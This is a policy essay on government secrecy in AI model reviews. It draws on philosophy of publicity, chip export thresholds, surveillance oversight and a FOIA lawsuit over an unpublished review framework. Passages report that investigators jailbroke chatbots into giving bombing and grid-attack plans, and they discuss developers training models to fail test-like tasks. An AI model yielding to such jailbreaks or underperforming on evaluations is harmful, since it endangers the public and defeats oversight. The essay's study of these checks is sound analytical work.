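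The philosopher David Luban suggested a revision, which the encyclopedia endorses. If publicity would defeat a plan, that counts against the plan only if people would have good moral grounds for defeating it. Criminals have no good grounds for escaping a raid, and a developer has none for training a model on the government's test questions. But if officials hid their list of trusted partners because excluded firms would object to favouritism, the objection would be fair, so the need to hide the list would suggest that something was wrong with it.

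The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He judged actions by their consequences and thought some could be right only if they stayed secret. A lie might do good in a rare case, but if everyone knew that such lies were permissible, people would lie too often. He added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. His argument is the most direct philosophical defence of deep secrets. The problem with such secrets is that nobody outside the "enlightened few" could check whether those few were calculating correctly, or for whose benefit.

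### Secrets that the public has agreed to

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) described a conflict within democracy. Citizens need to know what officials do in order to hold them to account, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. He argued that officials may keep a secret if the decision to keep that kind of secret is itself open to public debate. For example, citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are tonight. Officials can also limit a secret by releasing part of it, or by releasing all of it later.

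By this standard, the government's classified AI benchmark is easier to defend than its unpublished framework. Trump's order announced that the benchmarking would be classified, so people could object, and several did. Outsiders did not learn until the framework was finished that it would stay private.

The weakness of this approach is that people may agree to a category of secrets without knowing what officials will put in it. Most voters would accept secrecy for "threats to national security", but they might not accept it for a request that companies stop pursuing a line of mathematics. A debate that is too general has the same fault as a maxim that is too vague. Thompson's condition is more useful if officials must describe the category narrowly and later show the public some of the secrets they kept in it.

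*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits his defence by considering what political authority is, rather than how officials should use it. It starts from the idea that authority is "content-independent", meaning that people have a reason to obey a valid decision whatever it contains. If so, a secret decision might still have authority over people who do not know its details. That would help explain why a company should comply with a lawful order even if it has not been told everything about it, though the order could still be unwise.

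### Who can judge the claim?

All these answers assume that somebody can tell a good claim of secrecy from a bad one, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that judges usually lack the expertise to contradict officials who predict harm from disclosure. Members of Congress could learn more, but a secret is more likely to leak as more of them see it. If only a few see it and they deliberate in private, the public has to trust them as it had to trust the executive. Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures are often the most effective check, although leakers and journalists are also unaccountable and may have their own motives.

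Sagar shows that outside checks are imperfect, but not that they are useless. A judge who cannot predict what a foreign spy would do with a document can still notice that an official has given no reason for withholding it, or has given a reason that applies to only one page. The record of the classification appeals panel shows that a second review can change the result. But executive officials sit on that panel, so its record is better evidence for internal review by other agencies than for review by judges or Congress.

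Technical claims about AI may also be easier to check than claims about foreign intentions. If the NSA believes that an exploit is dangerous, another cleared team can run it. A claim that publicity would have ruined a diplomatic negotiation can't be tested this way, because the negotiation can't be repeated.

### What officials can reasonably want to hide

Officials who defend a particular secret usually give practical reasons. The strongest is that some technical details are dangerous in themselves, such as working attack code or instructions for making a virus spread. This justifies keeping those details secret for as long as they are dangerous. It rarely justifies keeping a rule secret, because knowing who must submit a model for testing, for example, does not help anyone attack a network.

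Intelligence sources and test methods need protection too. If the NSA tests for a certain attack because it has intercepted a foreign agency's plans, publishing the test could reveal the interception. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train models on them. Schools avoid the same problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the exam paper secret. Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert-level questions, released most of its questions but held some back to detect models that had memorised the answers.

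Companies have trade secrets, such as their training methods and the launch dates of new models. They would probably not cooperate much with a government that published these. But a rule that officials write is not a company's trade secret, even if the company helped to draft it.

Advisers may be more candid if their words will not appear in the press. American law protects advice given before a decision much more than explanations written afterwards. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemption for internal advice does not cover final opinions that explain an agency's decision. The Court reasoned that the public has little need to read every rejected suggestion but a strong interest in the reasons an agency adopted. By the same logic, an NSA analyst's memo arguing for a lower threshold could stay private, but the government could not withhold the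 threshold's official rationale merely because advisers had discussed it.

Speed is a reason to act before consulting anyone, but not to keep a decision secret after officials have carried it out. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect the same afternoon, and Anthropic's announcement of it that evening did not slow the order down.

Fear of panic is the least convincing reason for secrecy, though it is sometimes a good one. American bank examiners use public criteria to score each bank from 1 to 5, but they keep the scores confidential because news of a bad one could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the collapse they feared. With encryption, officials could similarly justify a short delay to prepare clear instructions, since a warning is of little use if people don't know what to do about it. Officials who delay longer are assuming that the public cannot handle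 the truth. Bentham, writing about legislatures, answered that argument by saying that people will judge their government anyway, and that keeping them ignorant only makes them judge badly.

Nearly all of these reasons therefore justify hiding facts but not rules. The exceptions are rules that contain a dangerous fact and rules that people could evade if they knew them. Both exceptions might apply to the threshold in a model review.

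### A test in four parts

The philosophers' arguments and the objections to them suggest four conditions for keeping a particular piece of information secret.

1. Officials can name a specific harm from disclosure, including who could cause it and how.
2. No less secret method would prevent the harm, such as publishing a summary, removing a few details or waiting a month.
3. The secrecy ends on a set date or when a set event occurs, unless officials justify it again.
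4. Somebody who does not benefit from the secret can see the information, judge the claim and order its release.

The first condition draws on Bentham's demand for a specific mischief and Bok's burden of proof, but it is weaker, since officials need to show only a plausible danger. The second turns Thompson's partial secrecy into a requirement. It also addresses the vagueness in Kant's test, because officials must justify each item separately instead of defending a whole file under one broad description. The third, the time limit, allows for mistakes about the first two. The fourth responds to Sagar's doubts, because the other three would do little if the official who wants the secret also decided whether it met them.

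Existing law already has similar requirements. The executive order on classification requires officials to be able to describe the harm disclosure would cause and to set an end date for secrecy, and it allows appeals. The Tshwane Principles, drafted by 22 organisations with experts from more than 70 countries and issued in 2013, also call for a real security interest, the least restrictive means and independent oversight. But the executive order's limits apply only to classified information, so they do not cover the text of the August framework, which is reportedly unclassified.

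### Seven items in a model review

The table applies the first three conditions to the information that a model review produces.

| Item | Specific harm from disclosure | Less secret alternative | When secrecy should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and some may contain working attacks | Publish the skills tested and some old questions | When testers retire the question and any flaw in it is fixed |
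| Threshold | Disputed | Describe the level of ability in words | At once for the description, and at the next revision for the exact score |
| List of reviewed models | Rivals learn about unreleased products, and thieves learn what to steal | Publish the number of reviews | When the model is released, or after a fixed period if it never is |
| Duration | Very little | None needed | At once for the maximum, and after each review for the actual length |
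| Outcome | A detailed failure could show attackers where to look | Publish whether officials asked for a delay or other limits | When the company releases the model or fixes the problem |
| Reasons | The evidence may reveal sources or attack methods | Publish a summary and give the company a fuller version | At once for the summary, and on a set date for the rest |
| Access list | Partners may become targets for thieves | Publish the criteria and the types of organisation | At general release, except for names with a continuing risk |

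The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and weakest for the length of a review. A rival might guess that a model reviewed for 30 days had raised more concern than one reviewed for five. That could embarrass the company, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to attack a network.

Officials should disclose each model they review when it is released or within, say, a year of the review, whichever comes first. If they named models only on release, a model that they persuaded a company to abandon would never appear on the list. This is why VandeHei's report that officials had rejected several models is impossible to check. A one-year limit would protect product launches without hiding rejections for good. A year is an arbitrary choice, and a company still using the model internally might ask for longer, but it should then have to explain what harm would come from admitting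 that the model exists.

Officials sometimes overstate how hard it is to give the reasons for a decision without revealing the evidence. In June, Lutnick could have written that researchers had got Fable 5 to produce attack code despite its safeguards, without saying how. Anthropic itself published roughly that much. A one-sentence reason would have let outside experts ask whether other models could do the same.

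Whether secrecy is justified for the access list depends largely on who is on it. Anthropic named several of its first Mythos Preview partners, so large technology firms evidently did not think the publicity was too dangerous. A small water company with poor security might reasonably feel differently, because criminals could try to steal its access. An intelligence agency might not want foreign governments to know which tools it uses. Officials could withhold these few names and publish most of the list. Hiding the whole list would protect even partners that do not need protection from theft, and would protect the officials who chose them from charges of favouritism.

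The June order did not name anyone to judge these claims independently. The officials who run the review also decide what to reveal about it, so even the secrets they have good reason to keep fail the fourth condition.

### Would publishing the threshold help the wrong people?

Reasonable people disagree most about whether to keep the capability threshold secret. Supporters of secrecy worry that publishing it would tell adversaries how capable a model has to be before it alarms the US government, and therefore what American networks can withstand. They also expect that developers would aim to score just below a published threshold.

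Whether publishing a threshold would help a foreign intelligence service depends on how officials word it. "A model that can take over a simulated company network without human help" would reveal almost nothing new, since public evaluators already run such tests, but "a model that can defeat the defences of this naval network" would reveal a weak point. Officials may need to choose a threshold because of a specific weakness, but they can usually describe it in more general terms, closer to the first example.

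The second worry is more serious, but some of what looks like gaming is compliance. If a developer makes its model actually worse at hacking to avoid a review, the public is safer. Gaming is harmful when the developer only makes the model appear worse, for example by training it to fail tasks that resemble the test. Hiding the test questions protects against this better than hiding the cut-off does, because a developer needs to recognise the questions to cheat on them.

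A secret cut-off also tends to leak to the companies with the most reason to game it, because they can ask whether a model is covered. Suppose the NSA scores models from 0 to 100, and a company can estimate its own models' scores accurately. It asks about a version that scores 50 and learns that this version is not covered, so the cut-off must be higher, and it next asks about one that scores 75. Each question halves the remaining range, so three answers narrow the cut-off to a range of about 12 points, and seven find it to within a point. A real company would have fewer suitable versions and less precise estimates, but it could still learn far more than a university or a start-up with nothing to submit. A secret cut-off therefore gives large developers an advantage and does little to stop them from aiming below it.

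Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the exact cutoff score secret. Test results are noisy, so a developer that knew the cutoff could submit whichever of several similar versions of a model happened to score below it. Officials could address most of the concerns on both sides by describing the level of ability publicly and keeping the score private. Critics could reasonably object that a verbal description leaves officials too much discretion, since two honest reviewers might apply it differently.

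### What happened when the thresholds for chips were public

Companies can respond to a published threshold by selling products that fall below it, as Nvidia did after the US imposed export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. It put the limits into force quickly, but published them and invited comments. Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but fell outside the rule because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

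A year later Commerce replaced the limit on data exchange with one on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Less powerful chips could also need one, depending on their performance density, which is roughly their score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For chips like Nvidia's, the lower limits that mattered were a score of 2,400 and a density of 3.2.

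Nvidia then designed the H20. It could do about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (148 × 16 = 2,368), and its density was about 2.9. The chip was just inside both limits, but its large, fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia in a private notice that it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

Because the chip limits were public, analysts outside government could compare them with Nvidia's new chips and explain what Commerce had failed to measure. Nvidia had twice designed a product to fit just under the limits, which anyone who wants to keep AI thresholds secret can cite as evidence. But the second product, the H20, really was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at what Commerce had chosen to measure. Secrecy would have kept the limits from the analysts but not from Nvidia, which would still have learned them from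 its licence applications.

Secret limits on chips would also have been impractical, because a chip takes years to design and its maker needs to know which products it can sell. AI developers can change a model much faster, so they need less notice. They can also change how a model behaves under test, whereas a chip's speed is easy to measure reliably. The comparison with chips is therefore a stronger argument for publishing which kinds of ability trigger a review than for publishing an exact score.

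### A public charter for secret decisions

When an American agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government chooses between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The facts are as sensitive as anything in a model review, because each case concerns an unrepaired flaw.

For years the rules were secret too. In 2014, after suspicions that the NSA had known about a software flaw called Heartbleed, a White House official published a list of questions that agencies considered when deciding whether to disclose such flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained a redacted copy of the rules through a FOIA lawsuit. In November 2017 the White House published a full charter.

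The charter names the departments on the review board, which include Commerce, State and the Treasury as well as the NSA and the CIA. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it, and the others normally have five working days to say whether they agree with its recommendation. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the board decides, by a vote if necessary. The charter also lists what the board must weigh, such as how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, whether users would install a fix, and how much intelligence the flaw could provide. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

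Nobody has shown that publishing the charter for the vulnerabilities process, which covers decisions about software flaws, helped an adversary find a flaw. This weakens the claim that officials cannot describe how they make a decision without revealing what the decision is about. An equivalent charter for AI would name the agencies, review stages, deadlines and factors they weigh, but leave out the test questions and results. The NSA has more influence over the AI review than over decisions about software flaws. It runs the secretariat for the vulnerabilities process, but Commerce has a seat on the board that decides. Commerce has no guaranteed say in designating AI models.

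The process does worse on the other conditions. Yearly reconsideration is a kind of time limit, but the board can renew a secret indefinitely. All the board's members work for the executive branch, so no independent judge reviews its choices. The charter also lets agreements with foreign governments or private companies keep some flaws out of the normal process, and the public cannot see how often that happens.

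The government has published few results. It reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years and kept secret. It did not reveal how many it was still withholding, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed. The process may also struggle with AI, because a single model can find thousands of flaws and a board of busy officials could not debate each one. If agencies use such models to search for flaws, they will have to decide most cases by general rules, which makes it more important that the rules are public.

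## How can outsiders check decisions they cannot see?

A public charter sets out how officials are supposed to decide, but only someone who sees the decisions can check whether officials follow it. The best evidence on who can do that comes from the oversight of surveillance. Judges, lawmakers and auditors with access to secrets oversaw the NSA for years before Edward Snowden gave its files to journalists in 2013.

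### What the overseers already knew

From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed about every 90 days. The records showed which numbers called each other and when, but not what anyone said. The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the programme, and Congress renewed the underlying law in 2011. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

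The phone programme lasted only two years after the leak. In July 2013 the House came within 12 votes of cutting off its funding. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it, and the next month Congress ended bulk collection. The official overseers already knew the main facts, but the leak revealed them to voters and to plaintiffs who could then prove in an ordinary court that the programme affected them.

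### Briefings for a few members of Congress

Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees have staff with security clearances and can issue subpoenas and influence the agencies' budgets, but fewer than a tenth of the 535 members of Congress sit on them. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each house and each party's senior member on each of the two committees.

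After 2001, the Bush administration briefed a similarly small group of lawmakers on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he could not consult his staff, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". A senator briefed on a classified AI benchmark under the same restrictions would have the same difficulty.

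Briefing more members of Congress did not solve the problem, because they could not repeat what they knew. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not explain why. In March 2013 he asked the intelligence director, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not lawfully correct it in public.

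The committees can question the NSA about AI reviews, but it is unclear whether testing a commercial product counts as an intelligence activity that officials must report. Other committees oversee Commerce and the Treasury, so no single committee naturally covers the whole framework. Protect Democracy told a court in September that Congress had not seen the rules.

Lawmakers also need people who can interpret what they see. In August, OpenAI announced a plan in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* to give oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. This could help committees with few technical staff, but a company whose own models are subject to review should not be their main source of training.

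### A secret court and its outside advocates

From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court refused 11 of roughly 33,900 applications. This figure understates how active the judges were, because they often got the government to change a request instead of refusing it. The presiding judge told Congress that 24.4 percent of applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially after the court raised questions.

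A more serious weakness was that the judges heard only the government's account of the facts. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the NSA was automatically comparing new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about one in nine, met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively", even though the court had been renewing the programme for more than two years. The court wrote and published its first full explanation of the programme's legal basis only after the leak.

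In 2015 Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to name at least five outside advocates who had suitable expertise and were eligible to see classified information. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that an appointment would be inappropriate. In 2018 such advocates argued that the FBI's rules for searching foreign surveillance data for Americans were inadequate, and the court partly agreed. The FBI later tightened its system, and its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. Auditors and public criticism also pushed the FBI to change.

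The court has no power over AI reviews, so no judge has to approve the designation of a model. Congress could copy the arrangement, with an advocate who has a security clearance arguing for the companies and users that a restriction would affect. This could work even in urgent cases. Surveillance law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps immediately if the government applies to the court within seven days. Under such a rule, Lutnick could have shut off Fable 5 the same afternoon, but would have had to defend the decision to a judge within a week.

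### Auditors who read the files

An inspector general audits an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors cannot order an agency to change a decision, but they can check officials' claims against the underlying documents.

In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The surveillance court had approved all four without catching these mistakes. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and his staff found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of the other 25.

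Audits help less when overseers do not receive them. An internal NSA audit counted 2,776 breaches of surveillance rules or court orders in the year to March 2012. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, received a copy only after the Washington Post asked her staff about it in 2013.

The inspectors general of the NSA, Commerce and the Treasury could each audit their own agency's part of the AI review. The National Cyber Director's office and the science office belong to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The president can also dismiss inspectors general at other agencies. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

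The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it has more distance from the president. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the office's investigators posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to help them. It took them less than 12 hours each time to get usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the power grid. The public can learn that result without reading the plans. But the investigators tested products that anyone can use, and they would need cooperation from a company or agency to test an unreleased model.

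### Boards and panels with clearances

In August 2013 Obama appointed five outsiders to review the surveillance programmes, with access to secrets. They published 46 recommendations that December and concluded that the phone records had been "not essential to preventing attacks".

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a permanent bipartisan body, went further in January 2014. It found no case in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Three of its five members also concluded that the law did not authorise the programme. Both groups used secret files to answer a public question and published their reasons without revealing whom the NSA was watching.

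Both reviews came late. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but it had no confirmed chairman until May 2013, a month before the leak. Obama created his panel only because of the leak. A panel's findings also depend on the question officials give it. The Clipper chip's reviewers, for example, covered the cipher in their report but missed the flaw in the system around it.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and without the quorum it needs to act. In May a judge ruled the removals illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. Even a full board would have a weak claim to examine AI reviews, because by law it oversees measures against terrorism.

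### Whistleblowers

Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting intelligence director initially withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

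Official channels have not always protected the people who used them. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained about a wasteful surveillance project to the Pentagon's inspector general and Congress. He later gave unclassified information to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. Edward Snowden, a contractor, had weaker legal protection than a government employee, and Congress did not close that gap until 2018.

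NSA staff who test AI models can report concerns through the intelligence channel. Most employees of AI companies cannot, although some of them know what officials ask for in private. California protects certain AI workers who report catastrophic risks, which is different from reporting that officials chose trusted partners unfairly. Leicht argues that the law should protect people whose work involves both AI companies and defence agencies, because these workers have more to lose as the companies and agencies grow closer.

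### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

FOIA is the only one of these checks that anyone can start without a security clearance or public office. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, has used it to seek the unpublished framework.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Commerce's export control bureau and the Treasury, but not to the NSA. The group asked for records showing the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had announced in July. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

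The agencies had ten days to decide whether to speed up their work on the request. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the cyber director's office wrote on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office replied that it could not accept a request as an email attachment, so El-Mallawany pasted the text into another email. Neither Commerce's bureau nor the Treasury had acknowledged the request by 1 September.

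Protect Democracy sued all four that day. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing. The complaint sought proof of an adequate search by 15 September and the records by 30 September. The group argued that the records would be out of date within weeks because officials applied the framework again to each new model. Legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were also due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

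The suit quickly produced documents, and by mid-September the science office had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out, except that Michael Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories. It dropped the lists of participating companies but still wanted the documents that identified trusted partners.

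The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that they did so despite a September agreement with the group. They did provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the legal grounds for keeping it secret.

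| Records in the index | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | Classification, protection under another statute, internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | Classification, protection under another statute, confidential business information |

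The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. In August a White House official implied that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some passages may have been classified all along, in which case FOIA requires the government to release the rest if it can separate the two, but officials say they cannot. Alternatively, officials may have classified the document later. Obama's order allows this after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official.

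The government's other statutory argument, based on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also looks doubtful for the framework. The act exempts from disclosure threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and rules for a government review don't obviously qualify. In an ordinary intelligence case, the judge asks whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025). Seven pages of voluntary procedure might reveal some of these, but officials should be able to identify the sentences that do.

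Outsiders learned some facts even from the refusal. The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials said they withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists. The description and the stated reason support Sam Altman's statement that the government approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. The earliest message dates from the day before that model's limited release, though the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, names no company. Officials cited only the draft executive order as the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. They listed nothing they described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

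Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November, and no later one is known. The refusal came 84 days after the request, enough time for almost three 30-day reviews. This was still fast by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request in fiscal year 2025, when the government's backlog reached a record.

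Judges enforce the procedures of the Freedom of Information Act more readily than they overrule claims of secrecy. American Oversight, a watchdog group, won a ruling against an agency that closed delayed requests unless requesters confirmed within 30 days that they were still interested. Surveillance records were harder to get. In 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for a secret court opinion that had found some NSA collection unconstitutional. The Justice Department withheld it, then released a redacted version in August 2013, after Snowden's leak made the subject public.

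### Proposals for the AI review

De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with dangerous cyber capabilities. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
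4. How can a developer challenge a decision?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Her answer to the second question would change the review most. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless the officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Officials would have to choose one of five results, from approval to a legal restriction, and give written reasons. This would prevent a review from dragging on informally, but an understaffed agency might have to let a dangerous model through or restrict it before finishing the tests.

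De Mooy also wants annual public figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. The figures would show whether officials had rejected any models without exposing any attack method.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards as a check on the NSA's control over them. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The centres could plausibly catch technical mistakes, but many of them depend for their work on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They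 would therefore be less independent of the NSA than of AI developers.

The federation's other proposal has no such conflict. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could check whether it qualified, and a rejected firm could point to any criterion that officials had misapplied.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give a role to independent verification organisations, which check developers' models and safeguards. Leicht thinks a market of these organisations could grow faster than the government's own capacity. If they became better at testing than the NSA, the agency could no longer argue that only it had the necessary skill. He also suggests giving outsiders powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can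 issue subpoenas but cannot regulate.

Evaluators who compete for developers' business may be tempted to judge them leniently. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A law could reduce the risk by having the government assign evaluators or by funding them through a common fee. It would also need to guarantee evaluators access and a right to publish, so that a developer could not redact their findings as Anthropic did with METR's.

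Several bills would give outsiders or Congress more information, but none is known to have become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification, and confidential reports to Commerce on risks and serious incidents | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency duties, independent audits and security testing | Proposed by August 2026, not enacted |
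| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents | Proposed by August 2026, not enacted |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for AI workers who report dangers or lawbreaking | Introduced in May 2025, not enacted |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Leicht wanted Congress to pass a modest law quickly, even if its quality suffered somewhat, because laws written after a crisis tend to give the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act of 2001, which the government later used to justify collecting phone records.

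The incident bill would require serious accidents to be reported to congressional leaders, but not necessarily to the public. Without a published summary, those leaders could end up in Wyden's position, knowing something important but unable to disclose it.

### A security institute that publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can test unreleased models for dangerous abilities and publish some of what it finds. In May 2024 it reported tests of five leading models, which it identified only by colour. Simple jailbreaks worked on all five, but readers could not tell which company had the worst safeguards. That November the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published joint results from testing an Anthropic model before its release. Less than two years later, the American government told CAISI to stop publishing such work.

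The institute's account of Mythos Preview was more specific, giving the model's name, the simulated attack and the success rate. A foreign intelligence service would learn from it roughly how capable the model was, but not how to carry out the attack. The institute keeps some findings private for security or commercial reasons, so outsiders still cannot tell how representative the published results are.

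Britain is more open in only some respects. The institute belongs to a civilian science department, so it is more comparable to CAISI than to the NSA, and British freedom of information law does not cover the intelligence agencies. The institute has shown that testers can publish useful results safely, but it has no legal power to require companies to submit models, which is why Anthropic could decline to submit one in September.

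### Which checks depend on the people being checked?

The surveillance record suggests that overseers' access to the underlying documents matters more than their rank. Rockefeller was one of the most senior overseers but could do little with only a briefing. The inspector general's staff found errors in case after case because they could open the files. The public record probably understates how often overseers prevented abuses, since a request that officials drop after a judge's question rarely makes the news. But none of the official checks ended the phone programme in the seven years before the leak, and it ended two years after.

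| Check | What it could publish without hazardous detail | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Whether officials follow their own procedure | Agencies that give thin briefings, unless members use subpoenas or budgets |
| Inspectors general | Error rates and missing evidence | The president, by dismissing them |
| A court with outside advocates | Legal reasoning, with technical facts removed | Judges who appoint no advocate |
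| Cleared panels | Whether a programme achieves its purpose | The officials who choose the members and the question |
| FOIA | The existence, date and length of records | Agencies that classify broadly or answer late |
| Independent evaluators | Scores and a summary of the method | Developers that refuse access or pay for the work |
| Annual statistics | Numbers of reviews, delays and refusals | Officials, unless a law requires publication |

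Cleared panels and voluntary testing depend most on the goodwill of the people under review, who can decline to take part or limit what reviewers see. Briefings are only slightly better unless a committee is willing to demand documents. Inspectors general and courts are stronger models for checking a test or restriction that must stay secret, because an inspector general has a legal right to records and a court can be given power to stop an action.

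Outside checks would work better alongside a published procedure. An auditor who finds that a review lasted 50 days can report a breach only if a rule sets a time limit, and the public can judge the breach only if it has seen the rule.
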